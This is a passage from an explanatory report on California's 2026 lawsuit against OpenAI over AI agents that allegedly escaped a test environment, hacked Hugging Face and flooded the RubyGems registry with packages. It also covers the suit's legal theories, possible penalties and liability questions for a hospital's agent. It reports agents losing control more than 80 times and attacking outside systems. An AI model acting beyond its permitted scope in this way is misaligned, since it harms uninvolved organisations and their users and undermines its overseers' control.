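California sued OpenAI over that break-in on 16 November 2026, using older and more general laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning it interfered with rights the public shares. The second is that OpenAI, partly by misleading people about its safeguards, broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

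The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

Other allegations concern the software supply chain. RubyGems is a registry from which programmers install libraries, much as they install models from Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages there in May and June. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. Such an episode could harm a customer who has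 never bought anything from OpenAI.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Pointing to the same problem at other labs is a weak defence against the nuisance claim, but it might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

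The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, restitution, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every proven violation. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. Counting 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant would bring penalties of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting a misleading statement once for each of a million customers would bring them to $5 billion.

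A ruling for the state on the nuisance claim would mean that a developer can owe a properly sealed test environment to the public as well as to its customers. A ruling on the misleading statements could affect more suppliers, because the Unfair Competition Law isn't specific to AI developers. A seller that tells Californian hospitals its alliance membership makes a product safe would then have more reason to worry about that statement.

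The suit could also reveal facts that voluntary reporting didn't. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and answering subpoenas mostly with public material, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more.

But the case can't establish who would pay if the hospital's agent caused harm. OpenAI was running its own agents in its own tests, whereas the hospital's agent would combine one company's model with another's harness and a third's chips. Any of those companies could blame the others or the hospital's settings. The complaint makes no claim against a chip maker or an alliance, and the remedies it lists don't include damages for the organisations the agents attacked. The parties could also settle before any court interprets the law.

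California hasn't claimed negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In a separate suit about harm to ChatGPT users, Florida claimed both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't depend on how careful the company was, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as a way to govern the developers of large AI models, and expects the general law of civil wrongs to be the main way of governing them until regulation gets stronger.

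Negligence law would give an alliance's guidance some legal weight, because American courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive evidence. The hospital could cite the alliance's advice on isolating agents if the seller had ignored it. But a seller that had followed the advice could cite it in its own defence, which is another reason to check who wrote the advice.

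In the Associated Press article *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), some legal experts doubt that prosecutors could bring a criminal case, since nothing suggests that anyone designed the models to hack other networks. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compares a developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not intending harm but knowing it could happen. Civil suits look more promising, though Hugging Face chose not to sue. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already facing a suit over its agents' attacks in September, when Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question.

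Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, told Muncaster at the alliance's launch that the industry needs "agreed rules for liability when an agent exceeds scope". The hospital and its seller can already write such a rule for their own agent. Their contract could list what the agent may do and make the seller pay, up to the cap, whenever the agent does anything else, unless the hospital has changed the settings.
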